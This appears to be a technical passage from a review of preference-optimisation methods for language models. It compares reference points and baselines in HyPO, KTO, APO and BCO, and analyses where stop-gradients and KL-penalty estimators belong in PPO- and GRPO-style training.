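Yuan and colleagues' method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), changes the loss only for pairs that cause premature satisfaction. It replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ref}})$, so pairs with a positive reference margin keep DPO's weight. In the example with margins of −3 and −1, the weight rises from 0.119 back to 0.731. The change affects a large share of the data, since about 45% of pairs had a negative reference margin even with a reference model already trained by SimPO.

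The first experiment compared DPO and HyPO on Llama-3-8B Base with identical settings. The clip was the only difference, so the comparison directly tests the reference point's value. HyPO ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly by probability, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and its answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's.

HyPO's headline scores are higher, but they come from a version that adds a SimPO-trained reference model and an extra constant margin of 10. That version beat DPO by 8.9 points, averaged over both Llama-3 models and over raw and length-controlled win rates. Without the two additions, the lead was 4.7 points.

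Length may account for some of this lead. HyPO uses total log-probabilities, so negative reference margins should be more common when the preferred response is longer. Removing those margins gives such pairs more weight. On Mistral-7B Instruct, the full method led SimPO by 7.9 points in raw win rate but by only 0.5 after correction for length.

The clip also shifts the optimum away from DPO's. Suppose people are evenly split between two responses, and the reference margin for the first over the second is −3. DPO's optimum is −3, the same as the reference margin. HyPO uses 0 when the label favours the first response and 3 when it favours the second, so its optimum is −1.5, halfway between the reference margin and indifference. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favours the other response, HyPO trains harder on the error than DPO does.

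### Keeping or dropping the reference model

Supporters of reference-free training emphasise that it uses less memory and runs faster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saved at 70–140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues measured smaller savings on an 8-billion-parameter model, of about 20% in running time and 10% in peak memory per processor. DPO can get much of the same memory saving if its reference model is frozen, because the software can compute that model's log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model. TR-DPO can't do this because its reference model keeps changing.

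The usual argument for keeping the reference model is that it prevents drift and forgetting. Liu and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since removing the reference margin led to long, lower-quality answers. The model trained without the margin also gave more extreme probabilities to the end-of-response token, but those probabilities differed less between good and bad responses.

But DPO's loss constrains the policy only loosely. If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 100, the margin and the loss stay the same. The probabilities of individual tokens can also change a lot while the response's total log-probability changes little. In Liu and colleagues' runs, DPO itself greatly reduced the probability of the end-of-response token, and reduced it more at lower $\beta$.

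Meng and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show that the reference model guarantees little. None of these models was trained specifically on maths at this stage, so a lower score suggests forgetting.

| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
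| Llama-3-8B Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 |

SimPO lost more accuracy than DPO on two of four models and about the same on the other two, so the reference model may help preserve accuracy. ORPO also has no reference model, but it kept more accuracy than DPO on three of the four. Meng and colleagues attribute this to ORPO's imitation term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so its reference margin cannot do this.

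## What does KTO's reference point do, and what happens without it?

In KTO, a response gets the most weight in the update when its implicit reward equals the reference point $z_0$, and less as the two move apart. In the original ablation, fixing $z_0$ at zero lowered scores by about 4 points on each of two reasoning benchmarks and by almost nothing on three other tests. In a later comparison, zero mostly worked better. Changes to the shape of the loss had larger effects than changes to $z_0$.

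### An expected reward inside a sigmoid

Ethayarajh and colleagues based KTO on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain gains and losses. In that theory, people compare an outcome with a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less the farther they already are from that point. The theory's usual formula raises the distance from the reference point to a power of about 0.88. That exponent made training numerically unstable, so KTO uses a sigmoid, which also flattens on both sides of the reference point.

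In KTO, the outcome is a response's implicit reward $h_\theta$, and the reference point is the average implicit reward over the policy's own responses:

$$z_0 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[h_\theta(x,y)] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

So $z_0$ is the expected implicit reward, just as the usual policy-gradient baseline is the expected reward. But $z_0$ is inside a nonlinear function, the sigmoid. The gradient weight from the first section is $\lambda\beta$ times the sigmoid's slope, $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, where $v=\beta(h_\theta-z_0)$. The table gives this weight for $\lambda=\beta=1$.

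| Implicit reward | Weight with $z_0=0$ | Weight with $z_0=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.105 |

The label determines whether the update raises or lowers a response's probability. $z_0$ can't change that direction, but it can change how much weight good responses get relative to bad ones. Suppose a good response has reached an implicit reward of 2 and a bad one has fallen to −2. With $z_0=0$, both have a weight of 0.105. With $z_0=2$, the good response has 14 times the weight of the bad one. Raising $z_0$ in this example shifts training toward reinforcing good responses, whereas raising the baseline in PPO or GRPO shifts it toward penalising bad ones.

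The smaller $\beta$ is, the further $z_0$ has to move to change a response's weight much. At the default $\beta$ of 0.1, a response keeps at least half the maximum weight while its implicit reward is within about 18 of $z_0$. At 0.5, the top of the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for models that already perform well, that distance is about 3.5.

The weight also shrinks toward zero for good responses that the policy has made much less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because such a response may be mislabeled. They acknowledge that KTO could also neglect correct examples that are hard to learn, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data in that case.

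### How the software estimates $z_0$

KTO estimates $z_0$ from the mismatched pairs described earlier, separately in each *microbatch*, the small set of examples that the software processes together. For a microbatch of $m$ examples, the estimate is

$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\Big), \qquad y_{m+1}=y_1.$$

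If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 6, −2, 3 and 1, then $\hat z_0$ is their average, 2, for all four examples. If the first log-ratio were −6, the average would be −1 and the floor would set $\hat z_0$ to 0.

This average is only a rough substitute for the KL divergence, because the policy did not generate these responses. If they come from some other distribution $\mu$, the expected value before the floor is

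$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}] = \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The estimate is positive when the policy assigns these responses a higher probability than the reference model does. Since each response is paired with a prompt it wasn't written for, the estimate rises when the policy makes the dataset's general style more likely, regardless of the prompt.

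Ethayarajh and colleagues give a similar intuition. If the policy raises a good response's probability in a blunt way, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the policy has to learn what makes that response good. But no gradient flows through $z_0$, so the loss never directly lowers the KL divergence. A rise in $z_0$ only keeps the good response near the peak weight, so training keeps raising its probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the sole purpose of $z_0$ is to control where the loss saturates, or becomes flat, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes its role in the same way.

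The estimate is floored at zero because a true KL divergence is never negative. The floor makes the estimate less variable but biases it upward. Suppose the true average is zero and individual log-ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. With four pairs, $\hat z_0$ then averages 2.0 and has a standard deviation of 2.9, compared with 5 without the floor. With 16 pairs, it averages 1.0. $\hat z_0$ can also be too small if the policy learns to make bad responses unlikely after any prompt, which lowers the mismatched log-ratios.

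Noise in an independent baseline averages out on-policy, but noise in the estimate of $z_0$ doesn't, because a response's weight is a nonlinear function of that estimate. For example, if a response's implicit reward equals the true $z_0$, and the estimate is 2 too high half the time and 2 too low the other half, both errors lower the response's weight from 0.25 to 0.105 at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, they lower it by only 1%. Small microbatches should therefore do more harm at high $\beta$.

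Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation recommends at least four examples per microbatch and warns that a large total batch doesn't help if the microbatches are too small. The trainer computes $\hat z_0$ separately in each microbatch, even when it adds up gradients from many of them before updating the model. The recommendation is practical advice, not the result of a published experiment.

Using one estimate for all prompts also causes error. Karouzos and colleagues define $z_0$ itself as an average over all prompts. Log-ratios add up over tokens, so prompts that call for long answers tend to have larger KL divergences. If the divergence is 1 for a short-answer prompt and 41 for a long-answer prompt, a shared $z_0$ of 21 is off by 20 for both. At $\beta=0.1$, a typical response to either prompt then has a sigmoid slope of 0.105 instead of 0.25.

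*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits a program into functions and uses one reference point $z_0$ for the whole program's log-ratio and a second $z_0$ for each function's. With two Qwen models, this method beat ordinary KTO by a relative 8–12% on two hard coding benchmarks. But it also learned from separate test results for every function, so the second reference point may not be responsible for the gain.

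### What did removing $z_0$ cost?

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested several versions of the loss by training a Mistral-7B model with each for one pass over UltraFeedback. The Zephyr project had already fine-tuned the model on chat data. In the table, BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks and TydiQA is a multilingual question-answering test. The average also includes MMLU and HumanEval, where removing $z_0$ changed the score by at most 0.2 points.

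| Version | BBH | GSM8K | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.3 | 39.0 | 36.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 44.1 | 40.0 | 36.5 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 52.6 | 53.5 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO with $z_0=0$ | 49.0 | 49.5 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO with a log-sigmoid | 43.2 | 42.5 | 36.6 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
| KTO with a linear function | 6.1 | 42.0 | 33.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 |
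| KTO without a reference model | 51.6 | 47.5 | 36.8 | 9.7 | 38.8 |

Setting $z_0$ to zero lowered KTO's score by 3.6 points on BBH and 4.0 points on GSM8K. That version still beat DPO by 4.9 and 9.5 points, respectively, so more than half of KTO's lead on these tests did not depend on estimating $z_0$.

Replacing $1-\sigma$ in KTO's loss with $-\log\sigma$, the function DPO uses, lowered scores by 9.4 points on BBH and 11.0 on GSM8K but raised the TydiQA score by 5.4. Unlike the gradient of KTO's usual loss, the log-sigmoid's gradient doesn't shrink toward zero on difficult examples.

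The $z_0=0$ run still had a reference point. Its loss gave the most weight to responses to which the policy and the reference model assigned equal probability. The ablation therefore tests the effect of changing the reference point, not of removing it. The two versions are identical at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model and every log-ratio is zero, and they differ only once the policy has moved.

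The linear version comes closer to removing the reference point. The gradient of $\beta(h_\theta-z_0)$ is $\beta s$ for any value of $z_0$, so $z_0$ has no effect on training. This version's BBH score collapsed, but a linear loss also gives every example the same weight throughout training, and this lack of saturation alone could explain the collapse.

The evidence for a 4-point effect is also fairly weak. Every GSM8K score in these ablations is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. If so, 4 points is eight answers, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Other settings mattered at least as much. With the estimated $z_0$, raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 1.33 lowered the BBH score by 7.2 points. Since $z_0$ influences the balance between good and bad responses, retuning $\lambda_D$ might have recovered some of the loss from setting $z_0=0$.

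Ethayarajh and colleagues consider setting $z_0$ to zero a good choice only when the reference model has already had supervised training on the same good responses. The estimate then soon approaches zero anyway, and skipping it saves a forward pass. The starting model in the ablation had learned from a different chat dataset, so the ablation tested a setting in which they expected $z_0$ to matter.

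The version without a reference model still has a reference point, which is the policy's average log-probability. It assumes that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives every response the same probability, so $h_\theta-z_0$ becomes the response's log-probability plus the policy's entropy. (The paper prints a minus sign before the entropy, but it should be a plus, because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy.) A response gets the most weight when its log-probability equals the policy's average. This version needed $\lambda_D=1.75$, and using 1.5 or 2.0 lowered scores on GSM8K and BBH by several points.

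### Zero or the KL divergence?

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, provide a more direct comparison of the two values. Their APO-zero loss for a preference pair is

$$-\sigma(\beta h_w)+\sigma(\beta h_l),$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Because $\sigma(-u)=1-\sigma(u)$, this is KTO's loss on both responses with $z_0=0$ and equal weights, apart from a constant. They also tested KTO-pair, which is the same loss with the KL divergence as $z_0$. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes the zero anchor as unchanged likelihood under the reference model.

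They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 passes over each of four datasets with the same 32,000 prompts, using $\beta=0.1$. The table shows the average change in score across the 18 checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The benchmark's June and August 2024 versions contain different questions.

| Source of the preferred responses | KL, June | Zero, June | KL, August | Zero, August |
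|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | −2.89 | −1.99 | +1.18 | +1.26 |
| The model itself | −0.51 | +0.02 | +1.13 | +2.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of the model's answers | +0.79 | +2.93 | +2.92 | +4.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answers | −5.21 | −2.72 | +0.50 | −12.02 |

Setting $z_0$ to zero did better in seven of the eight comparisons and also led on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with all four datasets. Most of the differences are about the size of the variation between checkpoints, and each comes from a single training run. The one large difference favours the KL divergence. These results don't support a general rule that estimating $z_0$ helps, and they disagree with the KTO ablation more often than they agree with it. The two studies used different starting models and tests, and one trained for 18 times as many passes.

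A third loss, APO-down, lowers the probability of both responses but lowers the rejected one more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed it for models whose outputs are already better than the preferred responses. APO-down had the best average on the dataset made mostly by weaker models, at +0.64 in June and +3.52 in August. On GPT-4 Turbo's revisions it averaged −5.22 in June, about 8 points below APO-zero, whereas the choice between zero and the KL divergence changed the average by about 2 points there. No value of $z_0$ can turn KTO into APO-down, because KTO always raises the probability of a response labelled good.

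Hugging Face offers APO-zero for single responses as an alternative to the standard KTO loss. It needs no mismatched pairs, so it avoids KTO's minimum microbatch size. The documentation recommends it when the good responses are better than what the model would normally write.

KTO and APO-zero keep raising a good response's probability, but more slowly as its implicit reward moves past the reference point. Noise Contrastive Alignment, another loss in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, sets a finite target instead. If $u$ is the good response's score relative to the reference model, that response contributes $-\log\sigma(u)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-u)$ to the loss, which is lowest at $\sigma(u)=2/3$, or $u\approx0.69$. Above that point, the gradient lowers the response's probability.

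### A midpoint between good and bad responses

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive a different reference point from DPO. They train the policy as a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones, using the scaled implicit reward $r=\beta h_\theta$. For a good response with reward $r_w$ and a bad one with reward $r_l$, the loss is

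$$-\log\sigma(r_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-r_l).$$

This loss is always larger than DPO's on the same pair, so lowering it also lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss. The gap depends on $e^{-(r_w-\delta)}+e^{r_l-\delta}$, which is smallest when $\delta=(r_w+r_l)/2$.

Suppose $r_w=3$ and $r_l=1$. DPO's loss is 0.13, while the classifier's loss is 1.36 with $\delta=0$ and 0.63 with $\delta=2$. With $\delta=0$, the gradient weight is 0.05 for the good response and 0.73 for the bad one, so training mostly lowers the bad response's reward. With $\delta=2$, both weights are 0.27. Setting $\delta$ to the midpoint of the two rewards balances the weights, much as subtracting the mean reward does in a policy gradient. DPO does this automatically within each pair.

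When responses aren't paired, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) sets $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average reward of good responses and the average reward of bad ones. It keeps a moving average of $\delta$ across batches, which should make the estimate less noisy than KTO's, which comes from a single microbatch. Unlike $\hat z_0$, $\delta$ has no floor, so it can follow the rewards below zero if the policy makes both kinds of response less likely.

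Jung and colleagues compared $\delta=0$ with the midpoint on two models and two preference datasets, and the midpoint gave clearly higher win rates in all four combinations. They also trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on unpaired labels and compared its answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Changing only the reference point to the midpoint gave modest gains. The win rate rose from 12.2% to 13.8% without a correction for differences between the good and bad prompts, and from 14.8% to 16.2% with it.

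These experiments used the log-sigmoid loss, whose gradient stays near full strength for a response far on the wrong side of $\delta$. A badly placed reference point can therefore give one kind of response most of the gradient weight, whereas KTO's weight shrinks on both sides. This may be why moving the reference point away from zero helped consistently in these experiments but not in the APO experiments.

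### Unequal numbers of good and bad labels

Binary feedback often contains far more labels of one kind than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO under this imbalance by discarding up to 90% of the good responses before training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which left one good response for every ten bad ones. They raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full data.

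The KTO paper generally recommends choosing $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ so that the good responses have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. The best ratio was 4:3 on a mixture of three human-feedback datasets and 1:1 on UltraFeedback.

These weights don't correct $\hat z_0$, which counts every response equally. At a ratio of one good response to ten bad, 68% of microbatches of four contain no good response. As the policy makes bad responses less likely, the average log-ratio in those microbatches probably falls below zero, and the floor sets $\hat z_0$ to zero. KTO may therefore have run with a reference point of zero for much of that experiment, and it still did well. BCO's midpoint is less sensitive to the ratio because it averages the good and bad responses separately before combining them.

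The labels can also be unbalanced across topics. If a model writes well but codes badly, most good labels will come from writing prompts and most bad ones from coding prompts. BCO handles this by giving more weight to bad responses whose prompts resemble those in the good set. It estimates the resemblance with a small classifier.

Jung and colleagues tested this correction on data in which only a quarter of the prompts had both a good and a bad response. For the rest, one task supplied the good responses and another supplied the bad ones. On the task that supplied the bad responses, KTO and the uncorrected version of BCO both did worse than the starting model, while the corrected version improved on it. The uncorrected version already used the midpoint, so a better reference point was not enough to prevent the drop in performance.

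## What would change if the gradient flowed through these numbers?

For some of these numbers, nothing would change. Average rewards from an external grader carry no gradient, and a squared loss centred on its own group mean gives the same update whether or not the software detaches the mean. But attaching PPO's critic to the policy loss would push the critic's predictions away from the true rewards, and attaching KTO's $z_0$ would push the policy toward or away from the reference model, depending on the labels. Most of the experimental evidence concerns the KL penalty, which developers either detach and add to the reward or differentiate in the loss. These two choices can give very different updates.

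### What detaching leaves out

Let $f(y,\theta)$ be any number computed for a response. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, start from a product rule for its average:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f] = \mathbb{E}[f\,s] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta f].$$

The first term comes from changes in which responses the policy samples, and the second from changes in $f$ for a given response. Differentiating $f$ on a fixed batch gives only the second term, while differentiating the product of $\log\pi_\theta$ and a detached $f$ gives only the first.

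A grader scores finished text, so the software has no record linking the grade to the model's parameters. The second term is therefore zero for the reward, and detaching the average reward in RLOO or GRPO has no effect. The exception is a reward that includes a KL penalty computed from the policy's log-probabilities. In Lambert's description of PPO, the software computes and stores those log-probabilities once, when it generates the responses, which amounts to detaching them.

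On the first PPO step after sampling, the numerator and denominator of the ratio $\rho_t$ are equal. The denominator is a stored number, detached from the gradient, so the ratio's gradient is the gradient of the token's log-probability. If the gradient also flowed through the denominator, the two contributions would cancel and the policy would learn nothing from that step.

### A critic attached to the policy loss

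Suppose the baseline $b_\theta$ comes from a network, and the software leaves it attached in the loss $-(r-b_\theta)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The gradient is

$$-(r-b_\theta)\,s + \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta b_\theta.$$

The baseline doesn't depend on the response, so the second term averages to $\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_\theta]\,\nabla b_\theta = -H\,\nabla b_\theta$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so this term raises the baseline regardless of the rewards.

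PPO's ratio form, $-\rho\,(r-b_\theta)$, has the opposite problem. Its extra gradient term averages to $+\nabla b_\theta$, so gradient descent lowers the baseline. The attached loss is an estimate of $-(\mathbb{E}[r]-b_\theta)$, which training can reduce by lowering the predicted reward. With the baseline detached, the two losses have identical gradients on the first step.

The critic's squared-error loss would limit the drift. If that loss is $\tfrac{c}{2}(V-R)^2$ and each prediction can move independently, the prediction settles at $R+H/c$ in the logarithmic form and $R-1/c$ in the ratio form. Lambert gives 0.5 to 1 as the usual range for $c$. With $c=0.5$ and an entropy of 0.3 per token, a critic that should predict 0.5 would predict 1.1 in the logarithmic form and −1.5 in the ratio form.

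If the critic is a separate network, letting the gradient flow through the baseline makes the baseline worse. Some implementations save memory by using an extra output of the policy network as the critic. In that case $\nabla b_\theta$ also changes the shared layers, and therefore the policy, in directions unrelated to earning reward. Detaching the advantage prevents this, although the critic's squared-error loss still trains the shared layers.

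Lambert's code also detaches the critic's targets. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the target for one token includes the critic's predictions at later tokens. If the gradient flowed through the target, the critic could reduce its error by moving a later prediction toward an earlier one, which is based on less of the response.

### Why the group mean cancels in a squared loss

Let $a_i$ be a number that depends on the policy, for each of $G$ responses, and let $\bar a$ be their mean. Differentiating a squared loss through everything gives

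$$\nabla\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2 = 2\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)\,\nabla a_i \;-\; 2\,\nabla\bar a\sum_i (a_i-\bar a).$$

Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the last term disappears in every batch, not just on average. Attaching the leave-one-out mean only multiplies the gradient by $G/(G-1)$. Other comparison points, such as a median or a mean taken from other prompts, generally leave an extra term.

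Because of this cancellation, regression losses with no stop-gradient can produce group-relative updates. If $a_i = r_i - \beta h_i$, the reward minus the KL penalty, then $\nabla a_i = -\beta s_i$ and the gradient is $-2\beta\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)\,s_i$. This is a policy-gradient update with the group mean as its baseline, as in the earlier variance result. Cao and colleagues show that the match holds for finite samples as well as averages.

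*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* starts from a loss with no baseline, the sum of $(a_i-a_j)^2$ over all pairs of responses. The gradient flows through both members of each pair. Collecting terms gives $G\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2$, which contains the group mean $\bar a$. If the reference model is a frozen copy of the current policy, every $h_i$ is zero on the first step, so that step is the ordinary update with weights $r_i-\bar r$.

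A mean over sampled responses can also depend on the policy in a way that automatic differentiation misses. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, train a model so that the average features of its own responses match those of a reference answer, where a frozen network computes the features $\phi$. Software that differentiated this squared loss on a fixed batch would find no gradient, because the features depend only on the sampled text. They derive the gradient by hand from the score identity, which gives each response $\hat y$ the reward

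$$2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot\phi(y) - 2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_\theta}[\phi(\tilde y)].$$

The first part rewards similarity to the reference answer $y$, and the second penalises similarity to the policy's other responses.

### The comparison points in KTO and DPO

KTO's loss falls when a good response's implicit reward rises relative to $z_0$, or when a bad one's falls relative to it. If $z_0$ were attached, training could also reduce the loss by moving $z_0$ itself. The extra gradient would be

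$$\beta\Big(\lambda_D\sum_{\text{good}}\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v)) - \lambda_U\sum_{\text{bad}}\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))\Big)\nabla z_0.$$

Good examples would therefore lower the KL divergence and bad ones would raise it. At the start of training every $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$ is 1/4, so the effects of equal numbers of good and bad examples with equal weights would cancel. With ten bad examples for each good one and no correction, the policy would move away from the reference model because most of the labels were bad.

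The practical estimate of $z_0$ would make this worse, because it averages log-ratios over mismatched prompts and responses. To raise that average, the model would have to make responses more likely after prompts they don't answer. The extra gradient would vanish when the estimate is clamped at zero. The main ablations by Ethayarajh and colleagues don't include an attached version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

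DPO's reference model is frozen, so it has no gradient to block. Gradient already flows through DPO's other comparison point, the log-probability of the rejected response. Detaching that log-probability would leave the loss value and the sigmoid weight unchanged, but the gradient would contain $s(x,y_w)$ instead of $s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)$. The model would then learn to imitate preferred responses, with less weight on pairs that already have a large margin.

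The difference matters even in a simple case where each response has its own logit. Suppose one step adds either $s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)$ or $s(x,y_w)$ to the logits.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Gradient through both responses | 25% | 3% | 72% |
| Rejected response detached | 35% | 13% | 52% |

When the rejected response is detached, its probability rises, because most of the probability that the step moves comes from text outside the pair. In a real network with shared parameters, the usual gradient can lower the probabilities of both responses together, as described earlier. Detaching the rejected response would remove that particular push.

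### Where the KL penalty goes

By the product rule, the gradient of the expected KL penalty has two terms, one from the policy's sampling probabilities and one from the penalty's value on each sample. PPO detaches the penalty and adds it to the reward, which keeps only the first term. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss and differentiates it, which keeps only the second. The right choice depends on the KL estimator.

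Three estimators of the KL divergence from the reference policy are common. With $h=\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, they are $k_1=h$, $k_2=h^2/2$ and $k_3=e^{-h}-1+h$. For responses sampled from the current policy, $k_1$ and $k_3$ average to the KL divergence, while $k_2$ only approximates it. GRPO uses $k_3$, which usually varies less than $k_1$.

The correct gradient of the KL divergence is $\mathbb{E}[h\,s]$. In the two-answer example, with a solve rate of 0.8 and a reference model that chooses each answer half the time, it equals 0.22. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value lowers the solve rate toward 0.5.

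| Estimator | Weight on the score, in the reward | Average gradient | Weight on the score, in the loss | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $h$ | 0.22 | $1$ | 0 |
| $k_2$ | $h^2/2$ | −0.05 | $h$ | 0.22 |
| $k_3$ | $e^{-h}-1+h$ | −0.08 | $1-e^{-h}$ | 0.30 |

Tang and Munos (2025) derived the results for the loss in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. An estimator can therefore have the right average value but the wrong gradient, like $k_1$ in the loss, or the wrong average value but the right gradient, like $k_2$. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the match between $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss as a new finding, but Tang and Munos had already shown that both give the correct gradient.

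*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses stop-gradients to combine the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$. When this combination is a separate term in the loss, only its gradient affects the parameters, so the model trains exactly as it would with $k_2$, and the better value from $k_3$ appears only in the training logs.

In the loss, $k_1$ doesn't regularise the policy at all. Its gradient is the score, so adding $\beta k_1$ gives

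$$-(r-b)\,s+\beta s = -\big(r-(b+\beta)\big)\,s.$$

This is the same as raising the baseline by $\beta$, and the reference model doesn't affect it. *KLip-PPO* (2026) finds the opposite shift when the penalty measures divergence from the policy that generated the data. With a detached coefficient $\beta$, that penalty raises each sample's advantage by $\beta/\rho$, which on the first step is the same as lowering the baseline by $\beta$.

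In the loss, $k_3$ gives the gradient of the *reversed* divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. This still pulls the policy toward the reference model, but it changes the optimum. With rewards of 1 and 0, an evenly split reference model and $\beta=0.1$, the wrong answer has a probability of about 0.005% at the intended optimum and 4.8% at the optimum under the reversed penalty. In small simulated problems, Tang and Munos found that training with $k_3$ in the loss converged to the reversed penalty's optimum.

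When $k_3$ is detached and used in the reward, the result is the gradient of the intended divergence minus the gradient of the reversed divergence. In the table, this difference has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model.

Forgetting to detach $k_1$ in the reward would add a gradient term that acts as an entropy bonus with weight $\beta$, on top of the usual KL penalty. The optimal policy would then be proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\;e^{r/(2\beta)}$. If two answers have equal rewards and the reference model splits them 90–10, the policy should stay at 90–10, but training would move it to 75–25.

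### Long responses and old data

Tang and Munos identify a further problem in losses that apply the penalty token by token. An early token becomes part of the context for later tokens, so it affects their penalties too. Differentiating each token's penalty separately ignores this effect, even with $k_2$. Putting $k_1$ in the reward can account for it by crediting each token with the log-ratios of the tokens that follow.

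Data from an older policy add another bias. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO's penalty lacks the importance ratio that would correct it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open-weight model, adds this ratio and multiplies each token's $k_3$ by $\rho$. Differentiating the product gives

$$\nabla(\rho\,k_3) = \rho\,\big(k_3+1-e^{-h}\big)\,s = \rho\,h\,s.$$

The gradient flows through both the ratio $\rho$ and $k_3$, which restores the correct weight $h$. The ratio changes the gradient even on the first step, when $\rho=1$ and multiplying by it doesn't change the penalty's value. Detaching $\rho$ would undo this correction.

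The correction matters most for tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. If a token's probability is 0.001 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference model, the weight from $k_3$ alone is −99, while the correct weight is −4.6. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates and unstable training to these large weights. It also reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics.

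### Training with different placements

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths, using RLOO with five responses per prompt and penalty coefficients $\beta$ of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Penalty | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
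| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some settings |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Incorrect | Partial or complete collapse at every setting |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Reversed divergence, token by token | Stable |

Putting $k_1$ in the loss appears to add noise without any regularisation, and the effect can be large. By the baseline identity, at $\beta=1$ the penalty raises RLOO's baseline by a full point if the software averages both terms over tokens in the same way. Since the rewards were 0 or 1, no answer could then have a positive advantage, and training could only discourage answers, never reinforce them.

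Both stable versions did better with lower $\beta$. At $\beta=0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward beat $k_3$ in the loss on both models. The average relative improvement was 6% on maths and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

Shah and colleagues also trained on data from older policies, where none of the four versions has a correct gradient. The same two versions remained stable, but training was unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, with $k_3$ in the reward, and with no penalty.

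*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested all three estimators in the loss on Sudoku puzzles, with a model that doesn't generate text strictly left to right. Learning was much more stable with $k_2$ than with $k_1$ or $k_3$. This agrees with the gradient analysis, although the exponential in $k_3$ can also cause instability on its own when it applies to a whole response.

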